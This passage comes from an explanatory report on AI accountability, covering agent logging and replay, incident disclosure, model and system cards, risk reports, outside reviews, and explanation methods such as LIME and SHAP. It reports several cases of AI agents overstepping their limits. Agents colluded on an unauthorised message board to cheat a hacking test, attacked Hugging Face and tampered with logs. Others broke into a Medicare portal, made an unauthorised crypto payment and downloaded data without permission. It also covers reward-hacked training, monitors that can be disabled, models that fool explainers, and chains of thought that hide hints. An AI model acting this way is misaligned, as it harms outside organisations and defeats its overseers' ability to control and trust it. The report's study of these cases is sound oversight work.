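- the versions of the model and software, and the type of chip;
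- what outside sources contained when the agent read them;
- which tools have effects in the world that a rerun must not repeat;
- who holds each part of the record, if several companies ran parts of the system.

Mahale thinks that most monitoring tools already record enough to put the steps in order. Replaying the steps requires the rest of the records in the specification, which is more than the EU's AI Act requires. The Act's logging duties for systems like the lender's start in December 2027. Keeping track of the random numbers takes no extra work if the developers plan for it, but nobody can add it afterwards. The probabilities take up the most storage, and without them the estimates become less precise. No company has tried to meet the whole specification, so these judgments about effort and storage are informed guesses.

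The idea of keeping such records is older than today's agents. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) called for AI systems that could connect changes in an outcome to the data sources that caused them.

Tools that act on the world are the hardest part of rerunning an agent. An investigator can't send a real refund 100 times to see what the agent does next. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, which return prepared results. But a rerun may depart from the original run and look up a record that nobody saved. The investigator then has to invent a result or use the current database, which may have changed since the original run.

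### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* says that OpenAI investigated and found its own models responsible. The models had been trying to complete a test of their hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there were warning signs weeks earlier, and OpenAI accepted that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

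OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they note. They could reconstruct much of what happened from the agents' transcripts and messages. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary, *Brief independent investigation*, that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, which is a reason to store logs where an agent can't reach them.

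An investigator who replayed only one of those runs would miss much of the cause, because the agent was reacting to messages from hundreds of others. Axios describes a similar case, in which one model found material left by earlier agents and used it to gain access to OpenAI's systems. Mahale's requirement to record what outside sources contained would cover both cases, as long as the log treats a message from another agent as an outside source.

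Reading the transcripts could not settle why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* sets out what METR thinks investigators need:

- the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked;
- interviews with staff;
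- searches of the training data for similar incidents.

The researchers at OpenAI apparently had much less to work with. A reader commenting on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that the researchers had no access to the model responsible for 95 per cent of the activity, and had used one of the other models involved to help analyse the transcripts. According to the same comments, OpenAI let the researchers return twice for more information. Without the main model, they could not have replayed most of the runs, however good the logs were.

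Part of the cause may also lie in the model's training, before any run begins. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's automated graders probably rewarded successful cheating during earlier training, which would have made later cheating more likely. Replaying the July runs couldn't test this, because every rerun would use the already trained model. METR suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. This requires retraining a model, so only the developer, or someone with the developer's cooperation, could do it.

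### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system weeks before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. Emails and text messages later released in parliament establish when people found out, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

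| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

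OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a review of billions of agent runs, and at least another 29 to report it. The government was also slow, as the prime minister's office didn't hear until nine days after the email. But most of the delay was OpenAI's, and the prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

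OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. That finding is less reliable if OpenAI's log missed some of the agent's actions. Services Australia could check this finding against the portal's own records, if it still had them nearly three months later.

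The passages that Information Age quotes describe what the agent did but not why it kept going after the health institute's site had turned it away. An investigator could replay the run repeatedly from that refusal and count how often the agent stops, asks for help or tries somewhere else. The investigator could then add an explicit limit to the wording of the task to see whether it would have made a difference. This would require a copy of the portal as it was in June, because nobody should run the test on a live government portal and Services Australia began closing the gaps in September.

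### When outsiders hear about incidents

After an outside report exposed an incident involving a wiki, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by models (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In September it published the first six reports under a new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October its disclosure page had 19 reports. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

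Nineteen reports are a small part of what the companies are examining. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September, according to an Axios story quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Many may turn out to be trivial, but outsiders can't tell from the cases OpenAI chooses to publish.

In one published case, a model made an unauthorised payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. The log included the model's written reasoning, in which it questioned whether it had permission and then described the money as "effectively abandoned". The model therefore raised the question of permission before it paid. To learn whether its answer affected the payment, an investigator would have to restart the run from that question, replace the answer and see whether the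 model still paid.

In another case from June, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The grader, also an AI model, marked some of the answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour. OpenAI's report did not name the website, so outside readers can't ask its operator whether the site's records match OpenAI's account.

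## Documents that describe the system and its models

Few outsiders see a company's logs. Most of what customers, researchers and regulators know about an automated system comes from documents its makers write about the system as a whole. These describe the data they used, the system's intended purpose and their test results. Companies write some of these documents voluntarily and others because laws in the EU and California require them.

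### Four documents and their readers

A datasheet describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed datasheets, borrowing the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Whoever assembles the data answers questions about why they collected it, what it contains, when and how they gathered it, how they cleaned it, and who will maintain it. The answers help a developer decide whether the data suits a new model. A datasheet for the lender's past loans would give their dates, so a careful developer might notice that most of the loans in district D came from the year a factory closed.

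A model card is a short description of a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to state what a model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. The card is most useful to an organisation deciding whether to deploy a model that somebody else built.

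A system card covers a model together with the safeguards and software around it. For large language models, these cards are long and consist mainly of test results, sometimes including results from an outside evaluator. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, includes a summary of an assessment by METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all of this, but the assessment is therefore less independent than a reader might assume from METR's name.

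The newest of the four is the risk report, in which a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that Anthropic expected it might take on. The company now publishes a report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Such a report also covers models that the company uses internally but has not released, for which customers would never see a model card.

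### A model card for the lender

A card for the lender's formula might look like this:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | loan score, formula 3.2, pass mark 20 |
| Intended use | personal loans to adults; not for mortgages or business loans |
| Inputs | income, existing debts, years in work, address |
| Data | 4,000 of the lender's own past loans |
| Performance | correctly predicted repayment or default for 92 per cent of 1,000 test loans |
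| Known limits | less reliable for applicants with irregular incomes |
| Contact | the credit models team |

Even if every entry were true, the card would be of little use to someone investigating the refusals in D. An applicant who reads that address is an input can't tell whether living in D adds five points, removes five, or matters only for checking identity. The performance figure isn't much more useful. Only 8 to 12 in every 100 of the lender's past borrowers defaulted, so a formula that predicted repayment for everybody would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

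A fuller entry would read, "Address: residents of district D lose 5 points. Of 400 test applications from D, the formula approved 220. Without the deduction it would have approved 260." This gives the size of the penalty and the number of applications whose outcome it changed, 40 of the 400. Mitchell and colleagues ask for separate results by group, but a lender following their format would produce a similar entry only if it chose to treat the district as a group. It could instead report results by age and sex and leave out the district.

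The fuller entry is also only the lender's claim. To verify it, a regulator would have to run the formula on the same 400 applications with and without the deduction, or submit its own paired applications.

### How complete the documents are

In 2024 Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The cards were therefore more useful to an engineer who wanted to reuse a model than to someone who wanted to know where it might fail. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. The study predates the current generation of models, and its sample included many small projects by individuals and research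 groups.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large developers on how much they disclose about their most important models and how they build and distribute them. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop isn't a pure measure of growing secrecy, because the average can also fall when the scorers ask harder questions or add more secretive companies. For accountability, the more useful finding is that companies tended to publish results of tests of capabilities and risks, but were weaker on explaining their methods, involving third parties and letting others reproduce the results. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. The index suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

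The 2025 AI Agent Index records what developers have disclosed about the origins, design, capabilities and safety features of 30 agents, without calculating a total score. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

Studies like these measure whether a company has disclosed something, but they generally don't establish whether the disclosure is true. They couldn't do so at this scale, since checking one claim may require access to the model, the data and the staff. The lender would get full credit for naming its inputs even if it named the wrong ones.

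### A company that counted wrong

A disclosure can be wrong even when the company is trying to be open. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and staff came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR.

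Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the company found no further cases of similar severity. The wider search makes the count of four more credible than the earlier count of three. But Anthropic was still counting its own incidents, and the correction happened because staff were preparing records for an outsider.

Companies do disclose things that embarrass them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a passage in Anthropic's August risk report about filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company did not run them on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the public product, where the filters were on.

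### METR's review of the August risk report

The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the change followed the hacking incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends that rating with eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, being good at doing harm unnoticed). Others are that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Among other limitations, the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Setting out the claims separately improves on the model card because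 a critic can accept one claim and reject another.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did much the same for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on confidence in Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

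METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low matters more than the agreement itself, because it affects what to expect from the next model. If good training or monitoring had kept the risk low, the same protection might carry over. But if the risk was low because the models couldn't yet do enough damage, the argument weakens with a more capable model, even if nothing at the company gets worse.

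The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report acknowledges that monitoring misses some of what the company's agents do and that there are simple ways to disable it, but it leaves out the details, and this omission made the safeguards look better than they were. There is a decent reason to leave them out, since a description of how to escape a monitor could end up in a future model's training data.

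METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers saw only the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes, mostly to the wording, and kept their conclusions.

METR had already accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the argument for it. Anthropic's February report concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's review of that section (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model.

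### Trade secrets and confidential reviewers

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information from competitors, and they usually compromise by showing it to a reviewer in confidence. METR (2025) reports that, for the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

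A developer can still black out confidential details in an outside assessment. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they wouldn't with an ordinary model card.

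The access led to a disagreement with Anthropic. In its August report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, the point at which the company would start to worry about models improving themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the key evidence is blacked out, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

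Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to giving the public only a verdict. Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so it is too early to talk of auditing them. Companies and outside investigators should first publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to its client. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will leave the published evidence incomplete, and notes that the Hugging Face investigators did not publish their prompts or code.

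It is fair to ask whether METR is too friendly with the companies it evaluates. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check at all, because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such connections.

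The reviews METR has written so far contain more criticism than one would expect from a captive evaluator, so they don't fully support the charge that it is one. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. In Bovens's terms, it can question Anthropic and pass judgement but can't impose consequences, and it can ask questions only for as long as Anthropic lets it. The royal commission on Robodebt, by contrast, could compel people to produce documents.

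### Documents that go out of date

The August risk report covered the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August. METR's review of it appeared on 20 October, after Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1. This was not slow by the standards of ordinary auditing, but the models reviewed were three months old by then.

One remedy is to assess a company over a stated period instead of each model at its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Such an assessment covers models that a company uses but never releases, although it starts to go out of date when the period ends.

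Version numbers would solve most of the problem for the lender. Its card describes formula 3.2, and the log entry for the refused applicant also lists version 3.2, so the card applies to that decision. If a later entry listed version 3.3 and the newest card still described 3.2, a regulator would know that a card was missing. The lender would have to keep its old cards, because a court hearing the case two years later would need the one that was current in March. The scheme fails if a company changes a model without changing its version number.

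### A dossier for the courts

None of these documents is written for judges, and courts may have no settled way of using them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a way for courts to review the use of AI by US government agencies, which have reported 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact". American courts already review an agency's decision using an administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons behind it. Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" to that record for each AI system the agency used, documenting the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions.

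The proposal would not cover the lender, which is a private company. Suppose instead that a government agency used the same formula to make small business loans. An applicant who was denied a loan could challenge the decision in court, and the judge could use the dossier to find out which version applied, what the agency had designed it to do, and whether the agency had tested its effect on D.

Caputo's second proposal, a "material-model-change trigger", deals with documents that go out of date. An agency normally has to follow a set procedure to amend a rule, and the trigger would specify when updating a model counts as amending a rule. If the agency raised the deduction for D from 5 points to 8, an applicant from D whose other factors added up to 26 would go from 21 points, a pass, to 18, a refusal. That would be a rule change even if the agency's engineers called it an update. Moving the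 formula to a faster computer would not change the rule. Retraining a neural network is harder to classify, because no single line of the rules changes. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 applications and count the decisions that differ, but somebody would still have to decide how many differences are material, and whether ten refusals in D should count for more than ten spread across the country.

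Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and defer to it if it had, instead of deferring to its expertise as such. Caputo expects this to take fewer resources than reviewing each decision from scratch, because one evaluation of a system can cover thousands of decisions.

Judges might confirm that an audit exists without asking whether it was any good. New York City's department saw almost nothing wrong in bias audits where state auditors later found many potential problems, and a judge who deferred to the department would have missed them too. Caputo recognizes the general danger and argues that administrative law has long replaced questions of substance with questions of procedure, which take more and more time and work. A recent revision of the US limit on fine particles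 in the air changed one number, but it took three years, 700,000 comments had to be processed, and the preamble ran to 200 pages.

A dossier could become another 200 pages of the same kind. It is more likely to help if a court can test it against something the agency did not write. An applicant might submit paired applications that show a gap of five points where the agency had reported none, or ask an independent expert to rerun the logged version of the model. The agency may not be able to supply that version if it rents the model from a company that treats it as a trade secret, so it would need to secure access for courts and their experts when it signs the contract.

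## Readable models, simplified stand-ins and the system's own account

Even a complete dossier may not give a refused applicant reasons they can follow. If the lender uses its short formula, anyone can work out the reasons by hand. If it uses a neural network, it can offer a simpler model that imitates the network. If the system writes text, the lender can prompt it for an explanation. These explanations may look much alike, and Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, warn that a reader may be unable to tell whether an explanation came from the process that made the decision or was a rationalisation produced afterwards.

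### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should build readable models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that needs only age, sex and criminal record:

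- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both correct predictions and false alarms.

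The list looks like something a probation officer might have jotted down, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in the data. CORELS searches for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter list. Suppose the lender tries this on 1,000 past loans. A list of three rules gets 80 wrong, and adding a fourth rule, about district D, reduces that to 75. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 without the fourth rule and 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.115 with it, so the algorithm leaves the rule out. With λ at 0.001, the totals are 0.083 and 0.079, so the algorithm includes it. The lender should therefore record why it chose λ, as it should for the pass mark.

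A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. Rudin points out that if they mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. The chance of at least one error is 73 per cent for a survey with 130 entries and 3 per cent for a form with three. Readers can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects many don't know it.

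A readable model isn't necessarily fair. The first rule predicts an arrest for every male defendant aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. Another of Rudin's examples is a scorecard, which adds and subtracts a few whole-number points. It puts the risk of arrest within three years of release at 50 per cent for a 20-year-old with no prior arrests and 11.9 per cent for a 45-year-old with none. Because both models are readable, a defendant who disagrees with either can see which part to dispute.

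### The dispute over accuracy

When the data form a table of meaningful columns, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Many researchers think that readable models are less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the highest accuracy on large modern datasets often comes from complex models that even experts struggle to interpret. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

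These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on the data. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought large gains in image recognition, where "readable" is also harder to define. Nobody has written a short list of rules that lets a computer hold a conversation. But a loan application is a table with a few meaningful columns, so a lender that insists on a neural network should have to show what the network adds.

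Rudin proposes two laws. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. Under this weaker law, the lender might have to disclose that its network misjudges 75 loans in 1,000 and the formula misjudges 80. A regulator could then ask whether five fewer errors per 1,000 loans justify a model that nobody can read. Bryson also doubts that transparency reduces performance, but would leave the choice to vendors.

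The obstacle to using readable models may be more commercial than technical. Rudin infers from the documentation for COMPAS that people could understand the model if its owner published it. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but not for three short rules. Readable models also take more expertise and computing to build. Rudin admits that the stronger law, applied too broadly, could keep companies out of areas where machine learning would do some good.

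A model becomes harder to read as it grows. Bryson compares large rule sets to an orchestral score, and Rudin would probably agree, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Some older methods produce decision trees with 200 conditions where five would do as well. If the lender replaced its formula with a tree that large, the applicant could trace their own path through it, but a regulator would struggle to see how it treats district D as a whole.

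### Fitting a short formula near one decision

A lender that keeps its neural network can fit a surrogate model to it. One popular tool for this is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME doesn't try to imitate the whole network. It looks for a short formula that behaves like the network for applications similar to the one in question:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the application.
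2. It runs each copy through the network and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. It fits a formula with only a few terms, so that the close copies matter most.

The formula it chooses makes this total small, while keeping within a limit on the number of terms:

sum over all copies of: weight × (network's score − formula's score)²

The weight is exp(−distance² / σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. When σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

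Suppose again that the network penalises district D only for people with less than a year in work. For an applicant with four years in work, nearly all the close copies have more than one year, so LIME's formula would give the district a weight of about zero. That weight is correct for this applicant, but a regulator who took it as a description of the whole network would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the district.

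Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a network can behave so irregularly, even on inputs close to a single case, that no short formula fits. LIME can estimate how well its formula matches the network on the altered copies. The lender should report that estimate with the explanation.

LIME can expose a bad model whose accuracy suggests it is ready to use. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted old internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on posts not used in training. LIME's explanation of one decision showed that the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99 per cent of the posts containing that word were about atheism.

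### SHAP and the choice of reference

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, divides a score among the features of an application. One way to picture this is to replace a reference applicant's details with the real applicant's, one at a time. Each replacement moves the score by an amount that can depend on which details have already changed, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over every possible order, of which there are 24 for four features.

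For a formula like the lender's, which only adds and subtracts, the order makes no difference. If the features are independent, a feature's contribution is simply its weight times its distance from the reference:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

The refused applicant lives in D and has an income of 40, 4 years in work, debts of 6 and a score of 17. The table compares this applicant with three possible references, each with an income of 50, 3 years in work and debts of 8. The third reference is an average over applicants, one in ten of whom live in D.

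| | Reference outside D | Reference inside D | Average reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 23 | 18 | 22.5 |
| Income | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Debts | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Years in work | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| District | −5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Applicant's score | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Every column adds up correctly. A lender that compared the applicant only with other residents of D could truthfully report that the district contributed nothing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and propose a checklist of ten items for researchers to report. The most important item for the lender to report would be the reference it compared the applicant with.

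Averaging over orders can also make a penalty look smaller. The network deducts five points from residents of D with less than a year in work and otherwise scores like the formula. An applicant in D has half a year in work, and the reference is someone outside D with three years and the same income and debts. Starting from the reference, if the district changes first, the score doesn't change, because three years in work is enough to avoid the penalty. If the years change first, changing the district afterwards lowers the score by five points. SHAP averages 0 and −5, so it attributes −2.5 to the district and adds the other half of the penalty to years in work. But if this applicant moved out of D, they would gain the full five points.

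Correlated features cause a further problem. SHAP has to replace each detail it leaves out, and it can draw the replacement from applicants in general or from applicants who resemble this one in the remaining details. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. If most residents of D belong to one ethnic minority, the second method can assign part of the district penalty to ethnicity, even if the network never receives it as an input.

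Rudin thinks something similar went wrong when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores that included race as a factor. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a stand-in can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't use it. Rudin says COMPAS may not have depended on race beyond those correlations. If so, COMPAS didn't use race directly, but a regulator might still object to its effect on Black defendants.

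### What a stand-in is good for

Rudin argues that explanations of this kind must sometimes be wrong, because a stand-in that matched the original everywhere could replace it. A stand-in that agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader usually can't tell which. Rudin prefers to call them "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, are more favourable to stand-ins, comparing them to scientific models such as Newton's physics, which is wrong at very large and very small scales but good enough for most engineering. An engineer who knows where a model fails can use it safely, but a member of the public who is given a stand-in as "the explanation" doesn't know its limits and may be misled.

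This seems a better guide than a general rule for or against stand-ins. The lender's engineer can compare a LIME formula with the network on thousands of applications and discard it if it fits badly. The applicant can't make that comparison, because they have only one letter and no access to the network. A stand-in is therefore more suitable for helping the company find faults in its network than for justifying a decision to someone outside the company.

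### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one tool to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the explanations disagree. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

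Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. In the table above, the two largest contributions with the reference outside D come from income and the district. With the reference inside D, income is still first, but the district is no longer in the top two, so the explanations share one of their top two features and score 0.5.

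Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Sarpong and Commey say that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods measure different things. The table supports them, since −5 and 0 are both correct for the district. Disagreement is more informative when two methods use the same reference and the same assumptions about missing details, because then one of them may be a poor approximation. A company under investigation could exploit such disagreement by running six methods and sending the regulator the most favorable result. The regulator could prevent this by naming the method and the reference in advance.

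### Explanations that hide the real reason

A dishonest company could go further and build a model whose explanations look innocent, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP learn about a model from altered copies of real cases. Many of these copies look unlike anything a real person would submit, so a model that can recognise them can treat them differently from real cases.

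Slack and colleagues used data on criminal defendants, local crime and German borrowers to build models that based their decisions about real people solely on race or gender. The models relied on a harmless feature instead when given the altered copies of records that LIME and SHAP use to test a model. LIME almost always ranked the harmless feature first. SHAP was less affected, but it still usually ranked something other than race or gender first. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

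For district D, a regulator can guard against this deception more simply by submitting two realistic applications that differ only in the address. The deception works only if the altered copies look artificial. The model should process these two applications as it would those of ordinary customers, so the paired test could still find the penalty.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

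An explanation can be accurate and still not help anyone. Rudin gives an example from image recognition, where a common tool highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the result. For one photograph of a dog, the tool highlighted almost the same area for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the highlighting for "Siberian husky" would probably find it convincing.

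Experiments with people have had mixed results. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's explanations to people with no expertise in machine learning. The participants could pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and they greatly improved a bad one by choosing words for it to ignore. But Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. They also cite a study in which data scientists did not understand explanation tools well and couldn't use them effectively to find faults.

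The task may account for part of the difference. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, so an explanation that highlights it reveals a fault. A loan officer who reads that an applicant lost five points for the district may not know whether five is reasonable. The officer would need the default rates for D, which aren't in the explanation. A lender that relies on its officers to catch bad refusals should test them by slipping in known mistakes and comparing how many they catch with and without the explanations.

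### Asking the system itself

A language model can explain its decisions in ordinary sentences. Many now write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may be wrong about how the model reached its decision, as the testimony of Bryson's accountant may be, even though it reads like a record. Unlike the accountant, who may remember the case, a model questioned a week later has no record of it unless the lender supplies the log. Even then, the model can only write a new explanation based on that text.

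Researchers test these accounts by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

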